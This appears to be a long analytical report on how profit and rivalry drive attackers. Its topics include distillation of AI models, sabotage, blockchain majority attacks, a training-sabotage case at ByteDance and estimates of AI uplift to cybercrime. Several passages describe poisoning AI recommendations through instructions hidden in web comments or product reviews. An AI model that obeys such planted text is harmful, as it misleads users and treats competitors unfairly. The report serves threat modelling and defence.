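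One answer is worth almost nothing to a rival, but millions of answers on the same skill could save it years of work. A filter that judges each request separately therefore misses the attack, even if it judges every request correctly. The threat model has to include what a group of accounts can do together and what patterns their combined activity would show, such as thousands of variations on one prompt from accounts that share a payment method. Even this evidence can mislead, because an honest customer who analyses thousands of contracts also sends thousands of similar prompts.

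| | Fraudster with stolen cards | Rival developer | Business that wants recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Free use of the assistant, to resell | Research it doesn't have to pay for | More customers |
| A single action | A payment with a stolen card | An ordinary question | A request to summarize a page |
| Who is harmed | The card's owner and the company | The company | The users, and competitors with better products |
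| What it can lose | An account, occasionally its freedom | Access, lawsuits, foreign customers | Its place in search results, its good name |

The defender's main advantage against companies is that they are easier to punish than an anonymous thief. A company has a name, assets and customers, so the threat of a lawsuit or a public accusation may deter it even when the attack itself is cheap. The threat model should therefore include contracts and courts alongside account checks and pricing.

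Google's response to recommendation poisoning relies on this. Google now counts attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search service as spam, and it may remove websites that break its spam rules from the search results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the May 2026 change clarified existing rules without adding new ones. A business that gets most of its customers through search could lose far more money by being removed than it earns from the button.

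The penalty depends on knowing who was responsible. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* describes Cornell Tech research in which a single comment on someone else's page could change what an AI recommends. Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* (2026), a marketing agency's second-hand summary, says that 13 planted words put a recommendation into 38–51% of sessions with AI research agents. If that is roughly right, a business could get most of the benefit without putting its own website at risk.

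Legal threats are also weaker against the Chinese developers. The developers reached Claude through resellers' accounts, so Anthropic may have no direct contract with them, and an American judgment could be hard to enforce in China, where officials defend the technique. For these rivals, $L$ may be mostly lost access and lost business abroad.

### Proving who benefited

A rival can also obtain secrets through an employee who changes jobs. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files on the day he finished selling about $7 million in company shares, and resigned three days later. xAI also said that he had admitted the theft in writing, and that the secrets could save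 a competitor billions of dollars and years of research. Li has denied wrongdoing.

If xAI's estimate is roughly right, OpenAI had far more to gain from the files than Li did. xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and then permanently in June. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. She wrote that asking job candidates about their past work is routine and that penalizing it could make any employer liable.

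xAI's early success against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by a law firm, explains that a court order had barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. OpenAI withdrew its offer and Li never started, so xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took. The order may well have been worth it, since keeping the secrets away from a rival matters more than compensation. But a company that expects to do both should recognise that the first can undermine the second.

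Even if a case gets further, the company has to show that the rival used the secret. Developers often can't explain how their own models work, so an outsider may be unable to trace one stolen file to one ability. Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for progress that is too fast to be independent. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, an expert testified that a new company could not have developed its technology within ten weeks of a former WeRide employee's departure, and the court accepted this as evidence of copying. This argument is harder to make about AI models because every leading developer releases new abilities so often.

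A company can use an economic attacker model to identify which rivals would gain from its secrets, but in court it would have to show what a particular rival did. Distillation leaves better evidence than a departing employee does, because the requests pass through the victim's own systems. Anthropic could compare the timing of those requests with MiniMax's product plans. But to prove that the answers improved MiniMax's model, Anthropic would probably need MiniMax's training records.

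## Modelling adversaries who gain from a competitor's loss

A rival that buys the AI assistant's answers gets something it can use, but a saboteur may take nothing from the victim and spend money purely to destroy value, because a competitor's loss can be worth something in itself. The profit formula for theft suits this case badly because it assumes the gain is something the attacker takes, which an analyst can price by looking at what was in the account or what stolen goods sell for. To estimate a saboteur's gain, the analyst has to know who benefits when the victim does worse.

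Sabotage pays when

$$G + kD > C + qZ$$

Here $D$ is the rival's loss and $k$ is the share of it that the attacker captures, for example by winning the rival's customers. $G$ is any other gain, such as a successful bet that the rival's share price will fall. On the right, $C$ is the cost of the attack, $q$ is the chance of getting caught and $Z$ is the penalty. If the attack might fail, the analyst multiplies only the left side by the chance of success, because the attacker pays $C$ and risks $Z$ either way.

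Suppose an AI company pays $5,000 for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a rival's servers with traffic and takes its assistant offline for three days. The rival loses $2 million in profit. Half of that disappears because some customers do without an assistant, and the other half is split equally among five other providers, including the attacker. The attacker's share of the rival's loss, $k$, is therefore 0.1, and it gains $200,000, or $195,000 after paying for the attack. If getting caught would cost it $20 million in damages and lost customers, the attack pays only when the chance of getting caught is below about 1% ($195,000 divided by $20 million).

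In this example, the attacker destroys ten dollars of the rival's profit for every dollar it gains. It also has no stolen goods to sell, so the fraud checks that stop many thieves when they cash out would not affect it.

### Large prizes and few rivals

Economists first studied this problem in employees. In a tournament, rewards depend on rank, as when several managers compete for one promotion. A manager can improve their chances by working harder or by making the others do worse, and a bigger prize makes both more attractive. Lazear (1989) argued in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* that when pay depends on rank, narrowing pay differences reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm.

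The number of competitors matters too. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, considered lobbyists who can either improve their own case or damage a particular rival's. When one lobbyist damages another, all the remaining lobbyists benefit but only one of them pays. Konrad therefore calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. The denial-of-service example shows how quickly the incentive shrinks:

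| Providers that share the $1 million, including the attacker | Attacker's gain | Attack pays if the chance of getting caught is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | 5.0% |
| 5 | $200,000 | 1.0% |
| 20 | $50,000 | 0.2% |

A competitor's gain depends on how many companies the victim's customers would actually switch to. In a market with 20 AI providers, only two may be good enough at writing software to replace the one programmers have lost, and those two have much more to gain than the table's last row suggests.

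All of this is hard to test on real firms because saboteurs hide what they do. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) reports a laboratory test with 336 students. Groups of one employer and three workers stayed together for 30 rounds. The employer chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's prize and the two losers' prizes. Each worker then chose an amount of effort, which raised their own output, and an amount of sabotage, which lowered the output of the other two workers. Effort and sabotage both cost the worker money. The worker with the highest output won, but luck could raise or lower a worker's output by up to 60 units.

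A selfish worker should increase sabotage until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. Because luck varies over a range of 120 units, each unit of sabotage $s$ raises the chance of winning by 1/120, which is worth $\Delta/120$ when the gap between the prizes is $\Delta$. Sabotage costs $s^2/20$, so one more unit costs about $s/10$. Setting the two equal gives

$$s^* = \frac{\Delta}{12}$$

With the largest gap, 192, a worker should choose 16 units of sabotage. With no gap they should choose none.

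Sabotage rose by 0.041 units for each unit of the gap, about half the predicted 0.083. The students also sabotaged each other when it could not earn them anything. In the basic version of the experiment, they chose an average of 5.7 units at their own expense when there was no gap, compared with 11.0 when there was a prize to win. Some of this may have been confusion or boredom, but it suggests that an analyst who counts only material gains will miss some sabotage.

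Wording also affected the amount of sabotage. In the basic version, workers chose two neutrally named numbers, "number A" and "number B". When Harbring and Irlenbusch called the second number sabotage, its average fell from 9.5 units to 7.1. When the whole group could exchange messages, it fell to 4.4. Nobody could fine a saboteur in any version, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to $q$ and $Z$.

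Employers seem to have anticipated sabotage, since they offered unequal prizes 59% of the time in the basic version and about 85% of the time in a version where sabotage was impossible.

### Blockchains that pay for their own guards

Bitcoin's designers had to consider profit-seeking attackers from the start, because anyone can join the network anonymously. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of transactions to the ledger, and the winner is paid in bitcoins. If two versions of the ledger exist, the one with the most computing work behind it becomes official. An attacker with more computing power than all the honest miners together can therefore rewrite the ledger's recent entries. The usual worry is double-spending, in which the attacker pays for something, receives it, and then replaces the ledger with a version that omits the payment.

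Earlier computer scientists had asked what share of the machines could misbehave before such a system failed. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, argues that when anyone can join, we also have to ask whether it would be profitable to acquire that share. Miners keep joining until their costs roughly equal what they are paid, so matching their combined power costs about as much as the payments they receive. If $R$ is the payment for each block, and an attack lasts $t$ blocks and would yield $V$, then in simplified form the system is secure only when

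$$tR > V$$

Bitcoin miners have received an average of about $250,000 per block in recent years, or $36 million a day. Miners add a block about every ten minutes, so an hour's attack would cost roughly $1.5 million. To deter an hour's attack that would yield $1 billion, the system would have to pay miners more than $24 billion a day. These figures may overstate the cost of an attack, because the attacker also collects the payments for the blocks it adds. Budish finds that under idealised conditions the net cost is zero.

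Budish compares this with a bank, where a robber has to overcome the guards and the police who come to help them, and then risks prison. A blockchain that works without help from the law has only the guards, so it needs an enormous number of them all the time. For such a blockchain, $qZ$ in the sabotage condition is zero, so $C$ alone has to deter the attack.

Nobody has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, possibly because mining needs specialised machines that are useless for anything else. If an attack destroyed confidence in the currency, the attacker's machines would lose their value too. Budish estimates that this could make an attack thousands of times more expensive. But this deterrent depends on the currency collapsing, so it may not work on people who want that to happen.

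### The Goldfinger attack

*The Economics of Bitcoin Mining* (2013) describes a "Goldfinger attack", which aims to destroy a currency to gain some benefit outside it. The name comes from the James Bond villain Auric Goldfinger, who plans to undermine the dollar by ruining the gold that backs it. A government might attack a currency to stop criminals using it, or protesters might do so to make a point. An investor might have sold the currency short, which means borrowing coins, selling them, and buying them back after the price has dropped.

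Suppose an investor sells $500 million of borrowed bitcoins and then carries out an attack that cuts the price by 40%. The investor makes $200 million without taking any coins from the ledger. Budish's condition omits this profit because it compares miners' pay only with $V$, the amount an attacker could extract. The right side should be $V + G$, where $G$ is the attacker's profit from bets in other markets. $G$ depends on the size of those bets, which the blockchain's designers do not control. Budish (2018) already pointed out in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* that relying on a price collapse to deter thieves makes the system vulnerable to sabotage.

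*The Economics of Bitcoin Mining* models the problem as a game between Auric, who gains $A$ if the currency dies, and Bond, who represents its users and values it at $B$. Bond first chooses how much to pay miners, and Auric can then destroy the currency by spending slightly more. If $A$ is less than $B$, Bond pays miners $A$ and the currency survives, so its users pay a sort of tax equal to what Auric would gain by destroying it. If $A$ is greater, Bond isn't willing to pay enough to save the currency.

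Bond's position is worse when he doesn't know $A$. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from zero to $A_{\max}$. If Bond pays miners $x$, the currency survives with probability $x/A_{\max}$, so he maximises

$$(B-x)\,\frac{x}{A_{\max}}$$

Bond's best choice is $x = B/2$, or $A_{\max}$ if that is smaller, in which case the currency is safe. If the currency is worth $10 billion to its users and $A_{\max}$ is $20 billion, Bond pays $5 billion and the currency has only a 25% chance of surviving. Auric might not need to attack. If he can convince people that an attack is coming, they may sell, which lowers the value of miners' pay, drives miners away and makes the attack cheaper.

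In 2013 it did not seem possible to bet enough against Bitcoin to justify an attack, and *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining* considered governments the most plausible attackers. That judgment is out of date because investors can now bet against Bitcoin on large futures markets. But an investor with a huge short position has a broker who keeps records, and an exchange may refuse to pay out after an obvious attack. An anonymous double-spender has less to fear from $q$ than someone who has to collect winnings from a regulated exchange.

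The same reasoning applies to an AI company with publicly traded shares. A trader who has bet against the shares would profit from a long outage or a humiliating failure, even if no rival gained customers.

### Attacks on mining pools

Miners usually join pools, which combine their computing power and share the payments. Pools compete for members, and some have suffered denial-of-service attacks. In *Empirical Analysis of Denial-of-Service Attacks in the Bitcoin Ecosystem*, Vasek, Thornton and Moore (2014) reviewed posts on a Bitcoin forum from May 2011 to October 2013 and found 142 separate attacks on 40 services. Pools that had at some point held at least 5% of the network's computing power were much more likely to be attacked than smaller ones.

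We would expect this if rival pools were responsible. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of DDoS Attacks against Bitcoin Mining Pools* (Johnson, Laszka and colleagues, 2014) models two pools that can either buy more computing power or attack each other. In this model, pools have more reason to attack a large competitor than a small one, and large pools have more reason to attack than small ones do.

However, taking a rival pool offline benefits the attacker only indirectly. Each machine's chance of finding a block depends on the puzzle's difficulty, which Bitcoin adjusts only about every two weeks. If a rival goes offline for an afternoon, the attacker's machines find blocks no faster than before. The attacker benefits only if the rival's members switch pools or the rival stays offline long enough for the puzzle to become easier. Forum posts are also poor evidence of who ordered an attack. An extortionist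 would choose large pools too, so the pattern of victims supports the theory that competitors were behind the attacks but doesn't prove it.

### The intern at ByteDance

The best-known accusation of sabotage in AI development involves colleagues at one company. In November 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, told its staff that an intern had attacked his team's model training that June and July by altering code. It said he did so because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), people at ByteDance said that the intern, Tian Keyu, had repeatedly denied it and blamed other interns. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan.

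Tian now admits part of it. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports an October 2026 podcast in which he said he had stopped or frozen a fellow intern's programs about five times in ten days. He denied competing for computing power, saying he had plenty, and said he acted because the other intern was shutting down colleagues' work. In an interview relayed by 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), he said he had wanted to free up computing power for other researchers and called what he did a vigilante act.

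Former colleagues published a very different account on the day the podcast appeared or soon after, alleging that the disruption lasted more than four months and affected two projects. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) explains why their account is hard to reconcile with Tian's. The first project, LlamaGen, used fewer than 100 chips at a time when nobody was monopolising them. Much of the alleged tampering also made training go wrong while the chips kept running, which wasted computing power without freeing it for anyone else. These are one side's claims, and Tian had not publicly answered them when 虎嗅网 wrote.

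The sabotage condition gives a different result for each account:

| Account | What the attacker would gain |
|---|---|
| ByteDance in 2024: discontent over resources | Possibly a larger share of the computing power, or just revenge |
| Tian in 2026: he stopped another intern's programs to help colleagues | Nothing for himself except a sense of justice |
| Former colleagues: the tampered programs kept running | No computing power for anyone, so $k$ is about zero |

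An analyst could make the condition fit all three by adding a high enough value for revenge or justice to $G$. But if we infer $G$ from the fact that someone attacked, the model will fit any attack and so can't predict one. To call an attacker like this economic, we would want evidence that he would have behaved differently if the gains or costs had changed, for instance that he would have stopped if the team had shared its chips more evenly. The public accounts of this case don't settle whether he would have.

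The effort and risk of an attack are more useful to consider here, because they don't depend on the motive. An intern with a login can tamper with a colleague's training with almost no effort. The chance of getting caught may also be low, since training runs often fail for innocent reasons. The former colleagues describe months of rerunning jobs and checking logs before someone happened to notice altered code on one machine. Many people with access to the machines would have faced the same effort and risk, whatever they felt about their colleagues.

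The penalty was hard to predict. The first court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and rejected the claim for 8 million. ByteDance has appealed. Investors have put nearly $30 million into his new company. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that an engineer in Beijing received five years and ten months in prison for deleting another department's AI models and training data. His command ran for more than 17 hours after he went home and affected about 89 terabytes. The two acts were different, but the penalties were so far apart that an analyst should put a wide range on $Z$.

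### Sabotage between states

States may have more reason than companies to sabotage AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state close to building AI far more capable than people would threaten its rivals even if it meant them no harm, because it might dominate them or lose control of the AI. They expect the rivals to respond with sabotage, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none should race for dominance. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

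In the sabotage condition, the gain is the harm the state avoids. Let $H$ be what the state would lose if its rival succeeded, and $\Delta p$ the amount by which sabotage lowers the chance of that. The state attacks when

$$\Delta p\,H > C + qZ$$

Suppose a state considering an attack on its rival thinks that retaliation would do it a tenth as much harm as losing the race, and that the rival would trace the attack half the time. If the attack takes few resources, it is worthwhile as long as it lowers the rival's chance of winning by more than five percentage points. A government that is frightened enough of losing will therefore attack even if the attack is likely to fail and the risk of retaliation is serious. By Konrad's point about numbers, the threat is greater here because there are only a couple of leading states, and each would get much of the benefit from stopping the other.

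Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a commentary for the think tank RAND, doubt that the nuclear analogy holds. Nuclear deterrence threatens a state with retaliation after it attacks, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to strike first, at a project that has not yet hurt anyone, and the strike could start a war. Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states can't reliably see how far a rival has got. A state that misjudges this could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

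The size of $\Delta p$ is also uncertain, because a developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and move training to another site, so sabotage may only delay it. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is probably the closest precedent, and it slowed the programme without ending it. Delay can still be valuable if the saboteur is in the same race. But a saboteur who relies on repeated attacks has to count $C$ and $qZ$ each time, and the victim will be better prepared for the second attack than for the first.

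The proposal is much more convincing as a reason to include foreign sabotage in a leading AI project's threat model than as a reason to expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Keeping the peace this way requires each side to estimate the other's $H$, $\Delta p$ and $Z$ reasonably well.

### The thin record among AI companies

There is very little public evidence that AI companies sabotage each other. When DeepSeek restricted new registrations in January 2025, it blamed large-scale malicious attacks, but nobody has publicly shown that a competitor was responsible. Disputes that reach court or the press are mostly about one company taking something from another, such as model outputs, files or employees.

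Recorded cases of sabotage between AI companies may be rare because the incentive is weak. A company that copies a rival's model keeps most of what it gains, while a company that damages the rival shares the benefit with every other provider. A known company also has a lot to lose if an employee reveals the sabotage. But sabotage could be fairly common and still rarely be recorded, because a corrupted training run resembles an ordinary bug and a victim may prefer not to tell its investors. The incentive would grow if the market shrank to two or three leading providers, or if one large contract went to whichever model came first in a test.

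Sabotage may become common sooner among businesses that want an assistant's recommendation. A competitor who hid an instruction in a rival product's reviews might deliberately cause the drop in recommendations that Paeng found with the larger Claude models.

Suppose 10,000 shoppers ask for advice and the product loses 4,600 recommendations, in line with Paeng's result for Claude Opus 4.6. If one recommendation in 50 leads to a sale with a $20 profit, the victim loses 92 sales and $1,840 in profit. A competitor that picks up a quarter of those sales gains $460 for perhaps $50 of work. The gain is small, but $q$ is low too, because anyone who investigates will find the instruction in material about the victim's own product and may well conclude that the victim was trying to cheat.

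## Turning attacker incentives into an estimate of risk

An analyst who has shown that an attack pays still doesn't know how much harm to expect from it in a year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate that harm by multiplying four factors:

$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

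They apply the formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur altering invoices to a leading state's spies stealing weapons designs. For each kind, they first estimate a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI, and then how AI would change each factor.

### The baseline for one kind of ransomware

The most detailed example is about gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in exposed software, then steal data and encrypt files. The gangs are affiliates, which means they rent their ransomware from developers who take a share of each ransom.

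| Factor | Best guess | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1–40 | Successive shares of about 700 affiliates |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 | A compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Very wide | Nine uncertain steps multiplied together |
| Ransom, averaged over all successes | $165,000 | $50,000–$400,000 | 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000 |
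| Victim's recovery costs | $650,000 | $300,000–$1.5 million | Victim surveys |

The product is about $102 million a year. It covers only gangs that are large enough, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws. If a gang switches from buying stolen passwords to exploiting flaws, this estimate rises even if the total harm from ransomware does not.

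The nine steps include getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and spreading to other machines (65%). The attacker has to succeed at all of them, so small improvements at each step multiply. If AI raised the chance of success at every step by a tenth of its current value, the overall chance would more than double, from 6.4% to about 15%.

Murray and colleagues check their figures against known ransom payments. Their figures imply that each gang takes about $2.1 million a year, or roughly $600 million across all affiliates, which is reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis traced in 2024. But this check can't confirm the number of attempts and the success rate individually, because a gang that made 100 attempts and succeeded 12.8% of the time would take the same amount. An economic model needs a separate estimate of each, because attackers can choose how often they try.

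### How experts and simulated experts estimated uplift

To estimate the effect of AI on this kind of ransomware, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The experts gave estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them, a procedure known as a Delphi study. They estimated what each factor would be if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of five tasks for each of ten factors.

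Repeating this for the other eight kinds of attack would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from the estimates to produce a range for the total harm.

The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware case. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or attempts, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. Some of the agreement on probabilities is due to the fact that a probability can't exceed 100%. Still, the simulated experts seem least reliable on the factors that depend most on attackers'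 incentives.

### Three kinds of uplift

Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI can help attackers:

- **Efficacy uplift** is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it.
- **Volume uplift** is the total number of attempts with AI (actors multiplied by attempts per actor) divided by the number without it.
- **Target uplift** is an increased ability to attack larger, richer or better defended victims. It has no simple formula.

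If the scam gang's messages persuade two people in 100 to pay instead of one, its efficacy uplift is two. If the gang holds ten times as many conversations, its volume uplift is ten. Scamming finance directors instead of pensioners would be target uplift.

With the AI available in late 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine kinds of attack, and the chance of success also rose in seven. Volume uplift was largest for invoice fraud through phishing and for data theft using bought passwords. Ransomware showed no clear target uplift. The number of attackers targeting large power companies grew relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large companies increased less.

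The estimated harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But the falls are also partly a product of the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very high values.

No single factor was the main cause of the increase in all nine cases, and the number of attempts per actor was never the main cause. The simulated experts' explanation was that more attacks would attract the police and require more infrastructure. I wouldn't put much weight on this result, because the same simulated experts gave much lower estimates of quantities than the human experts did.

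For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates for late 2025 ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, even after leaving out the top and bottom 5%. For an AI that could solve every benchmark task, they ran from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The most likely value was $103 million in the first case and $196 million in the second. The $103 million isn't directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, because the baseline multiplies best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that AI added nothing. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

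### Which factors respond to profit

In a technical attacker model, AI changes only the chance of success. The same people make the same number of attempts, and more of those attempts succeed. In an economic model, a higher chance of success also makes each attempt more profitable, so existing attackers may try more often and new ones may join them. Harm per success can change too, if attackers can now go after richer victims.

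Murray and colleagues' approach falls somewhere between the two. Their experts estimated the number of actors and attempts as well as the chance of success, and the paper notes that a higher chance of success might attract more attackers. But the experts estimated each factor separately, and the calculation doesn't link the number of actors to what an attack earns, so incentives affect the result only as far as the experts considered them.

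Murray and colleagues conclude that money doesn't limit the number of ransomware attempts, so they base their estimate mostly on working time. By their figures, an average attempt brings in $10,560 in ransom, or about $8,400 after the ransomware's developers take a fifth. If each of the gang's ten members could earn $30,000 a year legally, the salary Murray and colleagues assume for a Russian cybersecurity worker, an attempt costs about $1,500 in forgone wages. Attempts are already so profitable that a gang would make more of them if it had the staff. AI that saved time could therefore increase attempts more than AI that only raised the chance of success.

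Each member would make around $150,000 a year, five times the assumed salary, so on pay alone we would expect more people to join. The human experts named some barriers. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an unknown gang may struggle to make a credible threat. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs would want to make many more attacks, which would be riskier.

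### An invented example

How attackers respond to profit matters most when an attack is close to breaking even. In an invented example, 100 actors each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $50,000 of harm, for a total of $1 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate to 4% and the number of attempts stays the same, the yearly harm rises to $2 million, which is the technical estimate.

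Suppose each success earns the attacker $20,000 and each attempt costs $300. Before AI, the expected profit per attempt is $100 (2% of $20,000, minus $300). With AI, it is $500. If actors and attempts per actor both double in response, there are 4,000 attempts and $8 million of harm a year.

| | Profit per attempt | Attempts per year | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | 1,000 | $1 million |
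| With AI, technical estimate | Ignored | 1,000 | $2 million |
| With AI, actors and attempts both double | $500 | 4,000 | $8 million |
| With AI, but each attempt costs $900 | −$100 | Few or none | Close to zero |

In the last row, a defence raises the cost of an attempt to $900, so the attack loses money even with AI. Attackers who weigh cost against gain would abandon it, but the technical estimate would still be $2 million.

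The doubling of actors and attempts is an assumption, and the response it stands for is the hardest figure in the model to measure. An analyst can at least make it explicit:

$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} = \left(\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the total number of attempts before and after the change, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the profits per attempt, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly attackers respond. The formula works only while the attack makes a profit. In the example, profit per attempt rises fivefold. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, attackers don't respond and the harm is $2 million. The harm rises to about $4.5 million if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and to $10 million if $\varepsilon$ is 1. The $8 million estimate requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.86. If a defence raised the cost of an attempt to $700, profit would return to $100 and the harm would be $2 million for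 any $\varepsilon$.

When attempts are very cheap, an attack can be profitable even with a tiny chance of success. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes this argument about profit-seeking attackers whose main constraint is human labour. If each attempt cost $10 and a success paid $20,000, the attacker would break even with one success in 2,000 attempts. An analyst who dismisses an AI agent because it nearly always fails could miss a profitable attack.

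Attackers may also try harder as a defence improves, at least at first. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a race in which an attacker and a defender both search for a vulnerability. The defender chooses first, and the attacker's most profitable effort is

$$a^* = \frac{1}{r}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v\,r\,m}{c\,\mu}} - m\right]_+$$

where $v$ is the value of the vulnerability to the attacker, $r$ is how productive the attacker's search is, $c$ is the cost of effort, $m$ is how fast the defender finds vulnerabilities, and $\mu$ is how fast the defender repairs them. The plus sign means that effort is zero if the bracket is negative. Take $r = 1$ and $v/(c\mu) = 16$. As $m$ rises from 1 to 4, 9 and 16, the attacker's effort goes from 3 to 4, back to 3 and then to zero, while the chance that the attacker wins the race falls from 75% to 50%, 25% and zero. An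 analyst who counted only attempts would think the first improvement had made things worse.

### What attackers earn and what everyone else pays

For each successful attack, the model needs both the attacker's gain, which helps determine how many attempts there will be, and the harm to everyone else, which determines how much those attempts matter. In the ransomware baseline, the ransom makes up only $165,000 of the $815,000 of harm.

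The gangs' income and the harm they cause can change by quite different amounts. If the share of victims who pay fell from 30% to 21%, roughly the level GuidePoint reported for its cases in late 2026, the gangs' income per successful attack would fall by 30%, but the harm per successful attack would fall by only 6%, because victims would still have to restore their systems. Most of any reduction in total harm would have to come from gangs attempting fewer attacks.

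For some crimes, the gap is far larger. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separated the direct costs of each crime from its indirect costs and the cost of defence. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over a billion dollars to prevent spam. If we attribute a third of that spending to the network, defenders paid more than $120 for every dollar it earned.

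MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* gives figures for another network, Grum, that imply an even larger gap. Grum earned nearly $3 million a year and sent almost 20% of all spam. Researchers at Microsoft and Google said spam cost the world $20 billion a year. By the same method, Grum caused over $1,300 of harm for every dollar it earned. The tenfold difference between the two networks comes mostly from the estimates of spam's total cost, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, but in both cases the attackers' income is a tiny fraction of the harm.

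Clayton (2020), who co-wrote the 2012 study, gave its headline figures across all cybercrime as about 10 cents per person for pure computer crime and about $100 per person for defence. The ratio of the two would exaggerate the gap, because the same defences also protect against fraud that has moved online, which cost tens of dollars per person. Clayton said the researchers got much the same result when they repeated the study in 2019.

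These figures matter when the AI assistant company estimates harm from scams. A gang that makes $100,000 with the assistant's help may cause banks and email providers to spend much more on new checks. But the company shouldn't count all of that spending as harm per successful attack, because most of it would continue even if one attack failed. It is better to estimate defence costs separately, as a yearly total.

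### The missing calibration

We can't yet measure well how attackers respond to profit, partly because nobody records most failed attacks. Murray and colleagues found one count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That would be about 160,000 attempts for each of the roughly 3,000 people they think work as affiliates. The count probably includes every scan or phishing email, whereas their own figure of 200 attempts per gang includes only serious attempts to break in. Two analysts observing the same attackers could therefore report very different numbers of attacks.

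Total cybercrime losses are also of little help in estimating risk. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It concludes that the data are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI. A 20% increase would add $100 billion of harm a year and could still go unnoticed.

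Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, but combine actors and attempts into a single volume figure. Their central assumptions imply that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. They chose the volumes and success rates themselves, as illustrations. Even if the estimate were right, the increase would be too small to detect reliably in the totals that Lukosiute and colleagues collected.

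The problem is just as serious in finance. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study what could happen if many financial firms relied on AI agents built on the same model. They call the attacker the new uncalibrated element of their model. An analyst might estimate how often faulty software updates occur, but attacks are harder to estimate this way because an attacker can choose when and where to strike.

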